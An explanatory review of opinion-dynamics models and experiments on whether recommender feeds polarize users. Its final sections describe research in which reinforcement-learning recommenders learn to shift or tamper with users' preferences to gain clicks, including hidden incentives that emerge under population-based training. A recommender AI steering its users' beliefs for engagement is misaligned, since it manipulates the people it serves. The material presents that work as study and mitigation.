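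When two equal groups influence each other, the outcome depends on the bias, b, and on homophily, h, which is the number of neighbours inside the group for each one outside. If b is at least 1, the groups go to opposite ends of the scale, even if homophily is very slight. If b is below 2/(h + 1), they meet at 0.5. Between these two values, they settle some distance apart, short of the extremes. With h = 4, the lower of these values is 0.4, and at b = 0.5 the groups settle at about 0.87 and 0.13. Groups that began at 0.7 and 0.3 would therefore move apart, while groups that began at 0.95 and 0.05 would move closer.

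Dandekar and colleagues did not estimate b from real people, so their result shows how biased people would have to be for polarization to occur, but not whether they are that biased. They also identified a possible remedy, which Sunstein had called "surprising validators". If people take an opposing argument seriously when it comes from someone otherwise similar to them, disagreement cannot grow at any value of b.

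### A system that chases a moving taste

Matrix factorization gives each user and each item a short list of numbers, and scores an item by how well the two lists match. In *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021) studied what such a system does if its users drift toward what it recommends. Their system turns each score into a predicted chance that the user will like the item, picks items at random while favouring those with high scores, and corrects the user's numbers after each response. The assumed drift makes users like high-scoring items a little more than the system predicts, and low-scoring ones a little less.

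With the amount of drift that Kalimeris and colleagues use in their main simulations, an item with a predicted 60% chance of a like has a true chance of 76%. The system receives more likes than predicted and raises its prediction. By the time the prediction reaches 76%, the true chance is about 85%, and the prediction never reaches the true chance. The researchers prove that the only resting point is where the user has no preferences, and that the system's expected corrections always lead away from it. In simulations with films, songs and artificial items, the predicted chances of a like moved towards 0 or 1.

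The proof holds no matter how strongly the system favours high scores, so even a nearly random feed would amplify tastes. The amplification therefore comes from the assumed drift, which in this model applies to every item, including those the user never sees. Stronger personalisation mainly makes the feed concentrate sooner on items that matched the user's initial tastes.

Kalimeris and colleagues also ran a three-week experiment on Facebook's video recommendations. They selected users for whom borderline nudity had made up more than a quarter of the videos they saw over a week. They cut the ranking scores of such videos by 90% for about 37,000 of these users and left the ranking unchanged for a control group of the same size. The treated users saw fewer of these videos, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. Showing them so much borderline nudity was evidently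 not the best way to engage them, although people may respond differently to political posts. The experiment did not measure whether users' tastes had changed.

### Disorder, consensus and polarization

User-user collaborative filtering recommends what similar users have chosen. *The effect of Collaborative–Filtering based Recommendation Algorithms on Opinion Polarization* (Bellina, Castellano and colleagues, 2023) models it with users who have no tastes of their own and click on whatever the algorithm suggests. The algorithm first draws a click history, favouring histories similar to the user's, and then draws an item from it, favouring those with the most clicks. The setting α controls how strongly the algorithm favours similar histories, and β controls how strongly it favours frequently clicked items.

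Take a history with six clicks on one item and four on another. At β = 1, the algorithm draws the leading item 60% of the time, in proportion to the clicks. At β = 2 it squares the counts, which raises the figure to 69%, and at β = 0.5 it takes their square roots, which lowers it to 55%. Over many rounds, a β above 1 leaves each user with a single item, and a β below 1 evens out the clicks. Whether everybody ends up with the same item depends on α:

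| Settings | Long-run result |
|---|---|
| β below 1 | Disorder: every user clicks on all items equally often |
| β above 1, α below 1 | Consensus: all users click on the same item |
| β above 1, α above 1 | Polarization: groups form, each with its own item |

Consensus is still possible when both settings are above 1, but it becomes very unlikely as the numbers of users and items grow. In the limit where users follow only their own histories, five users choosing among ten items would all settle on the same one in one case out of 10,000.

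The dividing line at β = 1 resembles the difference between SimpleICF and SimplePPR. SimpleICF suggests items in proportion to past choices, which on average leaves an unbiased user's mix unchanged, while SimplePPR exaggerates the leading item's share and makes the mix more lopsided. Standard collaborative filtering has α = β = 1, which puts it on the boundary, where users develop favourites but still see other items. Bellina and colleagues consider this the best setting, but a platform could easily cross the boundary by showing only the top-ranked items, which would exaggerate the leading item's share.

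With β fixed at 1, the model came closest to listening records from the music site last.fm when α was about 2, but the match was only partial. The model leaves out real listeners' tastes and friends.

### Two proofs about similarity

Two papers from 2024 make broader claims about systems that match people with similar items. In *Is Polarization an Inevitable Outcome of Similarity-Based Content Recommendations?* (Lee, 2024), users repeatedly move towards the median position of the items nearest to them. Lee's theorem is that if users are on a line and creators never move, the users gather in at most as many clusters as there are creators. The theorem also allows a single cluster, and in one step of the proof the total distance between users shrinks.

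The evidence for splitting comes from Lee's simulations, in which one crowd on a two-dimensional map breaks into two or three clusters. In the ten runs that Lee lists, the average distance between cluster centres is between 0.54 and 1.40. Two users chosen at random from the starting crowd would have been about 1.77 apart. The clusters are closer together than typical users were at the start, so the crowd fragments without moving towards extremes.

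*User-Creator Feature Polarization in Recommender Systems with Dual Influence* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2024) proves a stronger theorem, because in its model creators adapt as well as users. Each user and each creator is represented by an arrow. If their arrows are less than a right angle apart, the user likes the creator and both arrows turn towards each other. If they are more than a right angle apart, the user dislikes the creator and both arrows turn away. If every creator has some chance of reaching every user, and no arrow turns too fast, all the arrows eventually point the same way or split into two groups pointing in exactly opposite directions.

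This result runs against the usual advice to diversify recommendations. Random recommendations made Rossi and colleagues' reader milder, but here they guarantee that every repelling pair eventually meets. Showing each user only the k most relevant creators can preserve more variety. With 20 creators and k = 5, for example, four separate groups can persist. The theorem relies on users rejecting what they dislike, and it does not bound how long the process takes, so the two camps could form too slowly to matter.

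The choice of algorithm can also affect whether users segregate before they polarize. Zhao, Sasahara and Chen (2026), in *Segregation Before Polarization*, simulated 500 users who change both their opinions and whom they follow. One algorithm recommended posts whose opinions were closest to the user's, and another recommended accounts with similar connections. When opinions and connections changed at comparable rates, opinion matching sorted users into like-minded groups before their opinions had moved far apart. Polarization came later than with the account-based algorithm, but was stronger. If real feeds behave this way, a short study could find segregated users but end before they polarize.

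### Users who narrow on their own

In all of these models, the recommender narrows what people see or at best leaves it unchanged. Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar (2019), in *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, built a model in which it widens what people see. They wanted to explain a 2014 study's finding that film viewers' choices narrowed over time even when they did not follow recommendations.

In this model, users don't know how much they will enjoy an item until they try it, but trying one also helps them estimate the value of similar ones. Suppose four items are arranged in a ring, and a user expects a value of 0 from each. The user tries one, and it is worth 0.5. Their estimate rises to 0.25 for its two neighbours but only to 0.125 for the item opposite, so they try a neighbour next. If the first item had been worth −0.5, the estimates would have been −0.25 and −0.125, and a user who cared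 only about expected value would have tried the opposite item next. A sufficiently cautious user would still have chosen a neighbour, because they would have been less uncertain about its value. Such users can therefore keep choosing similar items even after a disappointment.

Aridor and colleagues simulated populations of 100 users, each choosing 20 items out of 200. The recommender showed users the part of each item's value that was the same for everyone, which gave them a reason to try items unlike those they had already chosen. When similar items had related values, users without recommendations made increasingly narrow choices. Recommendations widened each user's range but made different users' choices more alike, because everyone heard about the same good items.

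Among users who had no recommendations and did not mind risk, those with the most varied choices tended to be less satisfied. Their choices were varied because they had moved around the ring after disappointing items.

The result depends on what the recommender knows. Aridor and colleagues' recommender gives users information about quality that they lack, while SimplePPR finds the item that best matches the user's past choices. A real system may do both, and the balance could differ between films, where most viewers agree that some are bad, and political commentary, where each side may rate the other's best work poorly.

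### From books and songs to political beliefs

A model of taste can show what mix of items an algorithm will supply, given a record of choices. This part of the model applies fairly well to politics, because a feed can distinguish left from right without labels, just as the library algorithms distinguish red from blue.

Inferring beliefs from choices is much less secure. The model treats Ann's share of red books as her opinion, but she might own them because she reviews them or wants to rebut them. Bellina and colleagues use "item" and "opinion" interchangeably, so a listener who plays only one artist counts as polarized. That listener has narrow taste, but there is no neutral midpoint for them to have moved away from, and they need not think other artists are wrong. In Aridor and colleagues' model, a belief is a user's forecast of how much they will enjoy something. How much they would actually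 enjoy it never changes, so the model cannot show a recommender altering anyone's preferences or politics.

Political opinions also respond to reasons, which none of these equations represent. *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026) criticises models that update opinions by mathematical rules for leaving out the effect of what people say to each other. Two red books with different arguments might affect Ann differently, but the model treats them as identical.

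Dandekar and colleagues' parameter b also covers two kinds of behaviour. It describes which books a reader accepts in the library (selective exposure) and how a person weighs evidence they have already seen in the opinion model (biased assimilation). A reader could choose mostly agreeable articles and still judge both sides' evidence evenly, in which case b would be 1 for their clicks and 0 for their opinions.

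## The same feed under different theories of influence

When a platform starts showing people mostly posts by others who agree with them, whether their opinions become more extreme depends on how they respond to agreement and disagreement. *Will the Personalization of Online Social Networks Foster Opinion Polarization?* (Mäs and Bischofberger, 2015) compares two possible responses. If people collect arguments from one another, personalisation increases polarisation. If they move away from people they strongly disagree with, personalisation reduces polarisation because it keeps opponents apart. *The complex link between filter bubbles and opinion polarization* (Keijzer and Mäs, 2022) reviews this work and concludes that nobody can reliably predict the effect of personalisation without knowing how people influence each other online.

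### Collecting arguments

Mäs and Flache (2013), in *Differentiation without Distancing. Explaining Bi-Polarization of Opinions without Negative Influence*, wrote down the argument-collecting rule. Each person keeps S arguments in mind, and their opinion is

o = (arguments for − arguments against) / S

The top line is the person's belief balance, and the opinion runs from −1 to 1. At each step the program picks a person, i, and then a partner, j, whose chance of selection is proportional to

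(1 − |oᵢ − oⱼ|/2)^h

The setting h is the strength of matching. At h = 0 every partner is equally likely. At h = 3, someone with the same opinion as person i is eight times as likely to be chosen as someone half the scale away. The partner passes on a random one of their arguments. Person i adopts it and forgets the argument that i has gone longest without hearing.

Take Maya, who has three arguments for a proposal and one against, so her opinion is 0.5 and her belief balance is 2. Assume that her partner's arguments are all new to her and that she is equally likely to forget any of her four. Her chances after one exchange, in sixteenths, are:

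| Partner's opinion | Maya rises to 1 | Maya stays at 0.5 | Maya falls to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (four for) | 4 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 (three for, one against) | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| −0.5 (one for, three against) | 1 | 6 | 9 |

A partner who shares Maya's opinion is as likely to make her milder as to make her more extreme. On average, her opinion moves towards her partner's by (oⱼ − oᵢ)/S. Opinions polarize because some move outward by chance, and strong matching makes those moves hard to reverse. Once Maya reaches 1, most of her partners are also near 1 and have few opposing arguments to give her. If the population splits into camps at −1 and 1, the chance of a meeting between the camps is zero, so opinions stop changing. The only other state in which nothing changes is complete agreement.

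Mäs and Flache simulated this rule with h = 9 and 100 people, who all started at 0 with five arguments for and five against. After about 10,000 exchanges, opinions were spread fairly evenly across the scale. After 30,000, nearly everyone was in one of two roughly equal camps at opposite ends. If people had averaged their opinions instead, no one's opinion would have changed, because everyone agreed at the start.

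They also varied the strength of matching, h, with 500 runs of 20 people at each setting. Below h = 3, every run ended in consensus. At h = 3, one run split into two opposed camps, and at higher settings more did. A recommender that adds slightly to people's preference for similar company would therefore not change the final outcome in a population well below the threshold, but could split one close to it. Keijzer and Mäs raise this possibility against the argument that personalisation must be harmless because it adds little to what people choose for themselves.

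Forgetting matters in this model. Suppose Maya forgot nothing and heard eight new arguments from like-minded partners, six for and two against. Her belief balance would rise from 2 to 6, but with nine arguments for and three against, her average would still be 0.5. She would therefore become more extreme if she judged by the balance, but not if she judged by the average. The Bayesian reader in the first section judged by the balance. At 1.5 to 1 per argument, that reader's confidence would rise from 69% to 92%.

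The average opinion can rise even if nobody forgets an argument, provided people know the same opposing arguments but different supporting ones. Two friends might each know two arguments for a proposal that the other hasn't heard, and the same one against it. After they tell each other everything, both know four arguments for and one against, and both opinions have risen from 0.33 to 0.60. In a group-discussion experiment with 96 participants, Mäs and Flache found that exchanging arguments could drive groups' opinions apart without anyone shifting their opinion away from those of people they disliked.

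Even simulated users who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule become slightly more polarised when a personalised feed recommends items that match their views. The effect is statistically significant, and giving the users a preference for novelty does not significantly reduce it.

### Moving away from opponents

*Polarization on Social Media* (2024) gives a compact formula for repulsion. Opinions run from 0 to 1, and a person at o who reads a post by someone at s moves to

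o + α(1 − γd)(s − o), where d = |s − o|

Here α is the persuasiveness of the post, and γ sets how quickly influence weakens with distance d. If d is greater than 1/γ, the bracket is negative and the reader moves away from the writer. Opinions cannot go below 0 or above 1.

With α = 0.5 and γ = 2.5, repulsion begins at a distance of 0.4. On this scale Maya's opinion is 0.75. If she and an opponent at 0.25 read each other's posts, they move to 0.81 and 0.19. A second exchange moves them to 0.99 and 0.01, and a third to the ends of the scale. Reading a like-minded writer at 0.65 would instead have moved Maya toward the middle, to 0.71.

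A feed of similar people now has the opposite effect. Its most extreme users keep hearing from slightly milder people, who gradually pull them towards the middle. In simulations with 50 people, the researchers varied how many of the others each person could hear from, always starting with those closest in opinion. When people heard from only a few others, they formed groups that stayed fairly close together, unless even small disagreements repelled them. When they could hear from about 80% of the others, they reached consensus if they were hard to repel and split into two camps at the extremes if they were easy to repel.

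Repulsion can reverse the ranking of different feeds in the model from *Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model* (Araújo, 2026), which simulates 200 people with opinions from −1 to 1. In the online part of the model, people move towards posts less than 0.3 from their own opinion, ignore posts between 0.3 and 0.9 away, and move away from posts further than that. Each person has ten slots for other people's posts, so showing one writer means dropping another. Araújo compared a feed that favours similar opinions, a neutral feed that ignores opinion, and a controversy-seeking feed that favours posts about 0.8 away from the reader.

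Without repulsion, the neutral feed reduced fragmentation, while the similarity feed preserved it. With repulsion, the similarity feed became the least polarizing of the three. After 80 units of time, opinions were an average distance of 0.79 from neutral on the similarity feed, compared with 0.95 on the controversy-seeking feed and 1.00 on the neutral feed.

To explain the result, Araújo considers two equal camps at −y and y. Only posts from the other camp push people outward, so the speed of separation is proportional to y times the share of such posts in the feed. For the settings in the simulation, the formula gives these shares:

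| Feed | Camps at −0.5 and 0.5 | Camps at −0.9 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 50% | 50% |
| Favours similar opinions | 1.8% | 0.07% |
| Favours controversy | 99.9% | 1.1% |

Camps that start at −0.45 and 0.45 would take more than 250 times as long to reach the extremes on the similarity feed as on the neutral one. The controversy-seeking feed separates them fastest at first, but the separation then nearly stops because the camps are further apart than the distance the feed favours. Short and long experiments could therefore produce different rankings of the same feeds. Araújo describes repulsion as a contested mechanism and explores what would follow if it were real.

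### Ignoring distant views

Under a third common rule, called bounded confidence, people ignore opinions too far from their own. If two people's opinions are within a set tolerance of each other, both move to the midpoint, and otherwise neither moves.

To add a recommender to this rule, modellers make close pairs more likely to meet. A partner at distance d has a chance of selection proportional to d^(−γ), where γ is now the strength of the algorithm's bias. Suppose three people are at 0.40, 0.50 and 0.76, with a tolerance of 0.30. The two outer people are too far apart to influence each other, so the outcome depends on whom the middle person meets first:

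- If the middle person meets the one at 0.40, both move to 0.45. The third person, at 0.76, is now out of reach, and the group stays split.
- If the middle person meets the one at 0.76, both move to 0.63. The person at 0.40 is still within reach, and all three eventually agree.

With γ = 0 the two meetings are equally likely. With γ = 2 the nearer partner is chosen 87% of the time, so a split becomes much more likely. In larger simulated populations, this bias also produces separate groups at tolerances that would otherwise lead to consensus, and makes opinions take much longer to settle.

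However, nobody in the example became more extreme. Averaging can't move an opinion outside the initial range, so bounded confidence keeps people apart without pushing them outward. The groups it produces are also fragile. Mäs and Flache simulated people with a tolerance of 20% of the scale, who formed several moderate groups. When they gave people a 1% chance of being influenced by someone outside their tolerance, the groups lasted for a while but eventually merged.

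The three rules therefore predict different long-run results from the same change in the feed:

| Rule | Feed of similar people | Mixed feed |
|---|---|---|
| Argument exchange | Two camps at the ends, if matching is strong enough | Consensus |
| Repulsion | Moderate groups, usually close together | Two camps at the ends, if people are easily repelled |
| Bounded confidence | More separate groups, none beyond the starting range | Fewer groups, or consensus |

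Under bounded confidence, similarity matching can sort people into groups while their opinions barely move. In Zhao and colleagues' simulation, that kind of sorting came before polarization.

### Agents that read the posts

All three rules reduce a post to a number or a single argument. *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks*, from October 2026, replaces such rules with a language model that reads each post and determines how a user would respond. In the main experiment, 100 agents simulated this way discuss remote work, each connected to about five others. Each agent's opinion is one of eleven phrases, from "as strongly against as you can be" to the equivalent in favour, and a separate phrase describes how stubborn the agent is.

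At each of 200 steps, one agent writes a post of one to three sentences. Every recipient reads it and chooses a phrase for its new opinion, with no memory of earlier posts. Without recommendation, only the writer's connections receive the post. The researchers added recommendation either by creating 200 new connections before the start or by showing each post to four extra agents. In both cases they selected agents either by shared connections alone or by a score that combined closeness in the network with similarity of opinion. They repeated every condition ten times.

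The study measures polarization as the variance of opinions, which can't exceed 1 on a scale from −1 to 1, and extremization as their average distance from neutral. Without recommendation, polarization ended at 0.64 and extremization at 0.80, so the agents polarized considerably on their own. All four forms of recommendation increased both measures, polarization by 0.05 to 0.12 and extremization by 0.10 to 0.12.

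But agents with recommendations also read more posts. To allow for this, the researchers stopped each recommendation condition once its agents had received as many posts as the agents without recommendations received in 200 steps, which took about 113 steps on average. The next table shows the increases for the conditions with the smallest and largest effects on polarization.

| Recommendation | Polarization, same number of steps | Polarization, same number of posts received | Extremization, same number of steps | Extremization, same number of posts received |
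|---|---|---|---|---|
| New connections, by shared connections | +0.05 | +0.04 | +0.10 | +0.05 |
| Extra readers, by network and opinion | +0.12 | +0.08 | +0.11 | +0.07 |

Some of the apparent effect of similarity matching came from reading more posts. When the number of posts is held equal, the increase in polarization shrinks by roughly a fifth to a third, and the increase in extremization by a third to a half. The remaining differences in polarization are small compared with the standard deviation between runs, which is about 0.15. Very large amounts of recommendation sometimes produced less polarization than moderate amounts, possibly because they brought in more opposing views.

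The agents also responded to wording. Agents on the other side moved towards a post's writer by 0.23 on average when the post was polite, but by only 0.06 when the researchers added a dismissive sentence.

The agents' reactions are weak evidence about people, though. After reading an opposing message, agents moved further towards their own side in 27% to 40% of cases, depending on the language model, but they had been told in their instructions that agreement can strengthen a view and that a strongly opposing post can provoke "pushback". The simulation therefore shows what a mixture of reinforcement, persuasion and repulsion could do in a network, but not how common each is among real users.

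### When writers adapt too

Writers also respond to feeds, as the creators in Lin and colleagues' model do. Their responses can change readers' opinions even if the recommender shows the same share of opposing posts as before.

Under the repulsion formula with α = 0.5 and γ = 2.5, a reader at 0.60 who sees an opponent's post at 0.30 moves towards it, to 0.56. If the opponent learns that posts closer to their own supporters' views get more likes, and moves to 0.10, the same reader is repelled and moves to 0.66. An audit that counted opposing posts would find no change in the feed.

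Writers' adaptation also matters under argument exchange. If writers stop mentioning arguments that earn them few likes, those arguments become rarer everywhere, including in posts from randomly chosen partners. This would be an example of the change in supply that Clementson describes.

### Do people move away from opposing views?

Hiding opponents would do the most good under repulsion, so it matters whether people behave this way. *Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts* (Takács, Flache and Mäs, 2016) tested this in the laboratory. In the first experiment, 89 sociology students at the University of Groningen rated their agreement with various statements from 0 to 100. Then, for one statement at a time, they saw another person's rating and rated the statement again.

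Across 617 such exchanges, the students tended to move towards the other person, and they moved further when the initial gap was larger. The fitted equation implies an average shift of about 10 points at a gap of 50 and about 17 at a gap of 80. Students moved away from the other person mainly when the two already agreed so closely that there was little room to move closer. In a second experiment, the researchers manipulated how much participants liked the other person and found that dislike did not drive opinions apart either.

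This is good evidence against the idea that disagreement alone repels people. But the students in the first experiment saw only a number, without the other person's name, party or tone of voice. Most posts in a feed reveal at least one of these.

The experiments in *Polarization on Social Media* came closer to a real feed. The researchers recruited 199 people in the Netherlands through Facebook and showed them posts of 100 to 200 words about development aid and tax deals with multinational companies. They measured opinions before and after, and used the answers to estimate the repulsion formula. At a distance d from the post, the average reader moved towards it by

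(0.221 − 0.276d) × d

A reader half the scale away from a post moved about 4% of the scale towards it. At a distance of 0.8 the effect was zero, and at 0.95 the reader moved about 4% away. The evidence for movement away was weak, and such large distances are uncommon. If opinions were spread evenly over the scale, only 4% of random pairs would be more than 0.8 apart. In Maya's example, where repulsion began at 0.4, 36% of pairs would be far enough apart for repulsion.

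When the researchers put their estimates into the 50-person simulation and ran it 10,000 times, letting people hear from a wider range of others reduced polarization, because there was too little repulsion to cancel the pull towards other people's views. A follow-up survey about a week after the experiment found that the changes in opinion had not faded and may have grown, though the researchers could not identify why.

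A second study gives less support to any theory of influence. Its 272 participants read short statements written by people from the first study, and their opinions changed no more than those of a control group that read nothing. Ordinary users' posts may be less persuasive than researchers' carefully prepared arguments.

The wording of the prepared arguments mattered in the first study. Some used the language of harm and fairness, which usually appeals more to the left, and others used the language of loyalty, authority and purity. The fitted model predicts that the most right-wing readers would move away from the position of an argument worded in terms of harm and fairness, even if they already agreed with it. These readers may have been reacting to wording that suggested the writer was on the other political side. A week later, however, taking the wording into account no longer improved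 the model's predictions.

The best-known evidence for a backlash comes from a field experiment by Bail and colleagues (2018). According to Araújo, Republicans who saw a stream of liberal content for a month became substantially more conservative. Keijzer and Mäs report that in another field experiment, by Levy (2021), people who saw content from the other side felt less negative about that side but did not change their political opinions. Araújo also cites studies of social networks over time that support repulsion.

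Bail and colleagues found that exposure to the other side can backfire, but their result doesn't show that the distance between positions was the cause. Content from the other political camp both takes a different position and represents a different group. If the group is what repels people, Sunstein's "surprising validators" from the reader's own side could present the same arguments without a backlash.

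On balance, the evidence favours the view that people are drawn toward opinions they encounter, but less strongly when those opinions are further from their own. This resembles bounded confidence with a gradual limit instead of a sharp one. Repulsion seems to be an exception that requires extreme disagreement or a sign of group hostility. If so, a feed that hides opposing views usually removes a moderating influence, and is more likely to keep people apart than to protect them from polarization.

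Keijzer and Mäs find ample support for argument exchange in studies of face-to-face discussion, but consider it an open question whether short social media posts convey arguments in the same way. The Dutch experiments can't settle this because participants read only one argument on each topic, whereas the theory concerns what happens after many arguments from the same side.

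## Recommenders that gain by changing their users

Most of the recommenders described so far show whatever suits the user best at the moment, and any change in the user's opinion is a by-product. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell made the stronger claim that an algorithm that maximises clicks does best by changing users' preferences "so that they become more predictable", because it can then show them items they are likely to click on. People with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so the algorithm would learn to make users more extreme.

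Russell (2023) repeated the argument in *Written Testimony* to a US Senate subcommittee, citing theoretical analysis and simulations. He appealed to common sense for the link between extremity and predictability, and said the platforms' secrecy made large-scale tests impossible.

zdgroff (2021), in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubted that today's algorithms could gain much in this way. Another participant suggested a simpler explanation: people click on extreme political content, so the algorithm shows it to them, and it makes them more extreme. The two explanations usually predict the same feed. They differ only when an item would lose clicks today but make the reader click more later.

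### Clicks now and clicks later

A next-click recommender picks the item with the best chance of a click. Reinforcement learning, a method that learns from rewards which actions pay off over time, can instead train a recommender to maximise

r₀ + δ·r₁ + δ²·r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward from the current item, r₁ the reward from the next one, and so on. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. At δ = 0, only the current click matters. At δ = 0.9, a click ten items from now counts about 35% as much as a click on the current item.

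In a simplified version of Rossi and colleagues' model, the reader has no anchor to the original opinion. After an item with position p (+1 or −1), the opinion o becomes 0.9·o + 0.1·p, and the chance of a click is ½ + o·p/2. Ten items from the same side move a neutral reader 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65 toward that side, and the reader then has about an 83% chance of clicking on the next such item. If the two sides alternate, the reader never moves more than 0.1 from neutral and clicks about 47% of the time, slightly less than half because each item follows one that moved the reader toward the other side.

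A next-click recommender ends up showing this reader items from only one side. It chooses the first item's side at random, with equal odds. The reader's opinion is then 0.1 or −0.1, so another item from the same side has a 55% chance of a click, against 45% for an item from the other side. A planner trained over a long horizon would make the same choices for this reader, because the agreeable item is more likely to be clicked now and also leaves the reader further from neutral, which raises later click rates.

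The example also shows that the recommender gains from clicks rather than from predictability itself. At 0.65, it can predict just as confidently that the reader will skip an opposing item. A reader who never clicks is perfectly predictable but has no value to the platform.

In *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025) reached a similar result for a bandit, an algorithm that learns from each response while balancing new options against the best one so far. Although their bandit is designed for users with fixed tastes, it can polarise users whose tastes drift towards what it recommends, especially if it rarely tries new options.

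### When a planner moves a reader across

Planning ahead matters when some readers click more than others. Suppose that a reader with an opinion o above 0 makes 1 + o clicks for every click in the formula, while everyone else makes one. For a mildly opposed reader, at −0.2, an opposing item gets 0.6 clicks and a supporting one 0.4, so a next-click recommender shows opposing items and pushes the reader's opinion towards −1. The table compares this with a feed of only supporting items.

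| Items shown | Total clicks, opposing items | Total clicks, supporting items | Opinion after the supporting items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.08 |
| 3 | 1.92 | 1.39 | 0.13 |
| 8 | 5.72 | 5.54 | 0.48 |
| 9 | 6.55 | 6.64 | 0.54 |
| 20 | 16.49 | 22.77 | 0.85 |

The supporting feed gets fewer clicks on each of the first five items, but its total overtakes the other feed's at the ninth. So a planner that looks at least nine items ahead will give up clicks now to move this reader to the other side. For a reader who starts at −0.5, it has to look 17 items ahead. If the planner discounts later clicks instead of stopping at a fixed number of items, moving the reader who starts at −0.2 is worthwhile when δ is above about 0.8.

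If both sides were equally active, the sacrifice would never be worthwhile, because the planner could get the same click rate by pushing the reader further in the direction they already lean. It also fails if readers hold on to their original opinions strongly enough. With Rossi and colleagues' anchor, a reader who starts at −0.2 never crosses neutral if the original opinion has at least five times the weight of an article.

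### Simulated recommenders that learn to steer

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) bases a definition on the difference between the two explanations. A recommender exploits "user tampering" if, in some situation, its recommendation differs from the one it would have made after the same training in a world where recommendations didn't affect preferences. The planner in the example above meets this definition but the next-click recommender does not, although both change the reader.

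Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source, and five users with different chances of clicking on articles from each. The "strong left" user, for instance, clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Whenever a user with a political side sees an article from the opposite side, their chance of clicking on their own side's articles rises on average, up to a ceiling of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on Bail and colleagues' backlash finding, then used Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning, to train a recommender to maximise clicks over 30 recommendations.

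With left-wing users, the recommender spent most of the first quarter testing their tastes with left-wing and centrist articles. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing articles, which those users rarely clicked on. In the second half it returned to left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users and left the centrist alone, because nothing it showed could change that user.

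An audit of the second quarter would have found a bias against agreeable items. The whole strategy depends on the backlash, which the evidence in the previous section suggests is an exception. The result also depends on how strong the backlash is. If each opposing article raised the strong left user's click rate by a tenth, seven would take it from 40% to the ceiling. The recommender would lose about 2.1 clicks by showing them and regain those clicks over the next six left-wing articles. If each raised the rate by only a fiftieth, reaching the ceiling would take 32 articles, more than the whole run.

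The tampering also gained few clicks over a crude strategy that recommended the first ten articles at random and then kept to the source with the best record. But Q-learning arrived at the tampering strategy each time Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained it.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulate users whose preferences are directions on a circle. The users begin near 130° and gradually adopt preferences they expect the feed to satisfy. In some regions of the circle, users choose less randomly, so a recommender can get more engagement from them. The researchers therefore assume, as Russell does, that predictable users are more profitable.

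Carroll and colleagues trained one recommender to maximise immediate engagement and another to maximise it over the long run. They trained a third for long-run engagement too, but gave it extra reward for items that users would have valued under two other sets of preferences, the ones they started with and the ones they would have developed on a random feed. The table gives total scores, and its last two columns show how the items users chose score under those other preferences.

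| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by random-feed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run engagement with penalties for shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Long-run training raised engagement by about a third, but users ended up choosing items that had slightly negative value by their original standards. The penalties removed most of this shift but reduced engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues also tried the method without access to the users' true preferences. They trained a model on records of past choices, used it to predict how users would change under a new recommender, and still ranked the recommenders correctly.

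Deciding which changes to penalise is difficult. A random feed only roughly approximates life without a recommender, and in Rossi and colleagues' model it also shifts opinions. Penalties tied to people's initial preferences also penalise changes of mind that users make for good reasons. Kasirzadeh and Evans object on similar grounds to rewarding a recommender according to a fixed model of the user, since the recommender would keep neglecting politics after the user had become interested in it. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they designed their simulation so that a long-run recommender would act on its incentive, which not every real setting would provide.

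### Steering without a long-term goal

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, showed how making a recommender short-sighted can fail to stop it from changing its users. A learner may have an incentive to change its users but behave as if it had none, because its training never connects its current choices with later rewards. They call such an incentive hidden, and found that a different training procedure can lead the learner to act on it.

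Krueger and colleagues tested this with a game in which a learner chooses between "cooperate" and "defect". Cooperating costs half a point now but adds a full point to the next round. Always cooperating earns 0 per round, compared with −½ for always defecting, but a learner that optimises only for the current round should still defect. Ordinary learners of this kind almost always did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many learners now cooperated. Each still optimised only for the current round, but those that happened to cooperate scored better and so were kept.

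The same team built a toy news recommender that predicts which type of article each user will click on. Showing an article increases the user's interest in its type, and users return more often when they like what they see. Population-based training improved accuracy faster, but it also changed users' interests faster and by a larger amount. The mix of users changed faster too, and a single type usually took over within a few hundred steps. The extra change appeared only in recommenders with more than 60% accuracy.

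A recommender can therefore make its audience more predictable without changing anyone's mind, if the less predictable people leave. In a study that follows only active users, these departures could look like persuasion.

Krueger and colleagues also tried moving each learner between separate copies of the environment, so that no learner would benefit from changes it had made. This largely worked in the simple tests but not in the news recommender.

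### Collapsing preferences, or holding them still

If users drift towards what they like, a recommender may gain little by planning ahead. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, represent users and items as arrows that attract and repel as in Lin and colleagues' model, except that only the users turn. If a system keeps showing one liked item, the tangent of the angle between user and item is divided by the same factor each time. When that factor is 1.1, a user who begins 60° away from the item is 34° away after ten showings and 14° after twenty.

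A simple recommender can therefore find any item the user likes, even mildly, and keep repeating it. Compared with a perfect match at every step, the total enjoyment lost stays below a fixed limit however long the feed runs. This recommender soon does almost as well as possible, so cleverer steering would gain almost nothing.

The users still change. Those who start near the same item all end up with preferences pointing in its direction, which Dean and Morgenstern call "mode collapse". Each group becomes uniform, but the groups don't necessarily move towards opposite poles.

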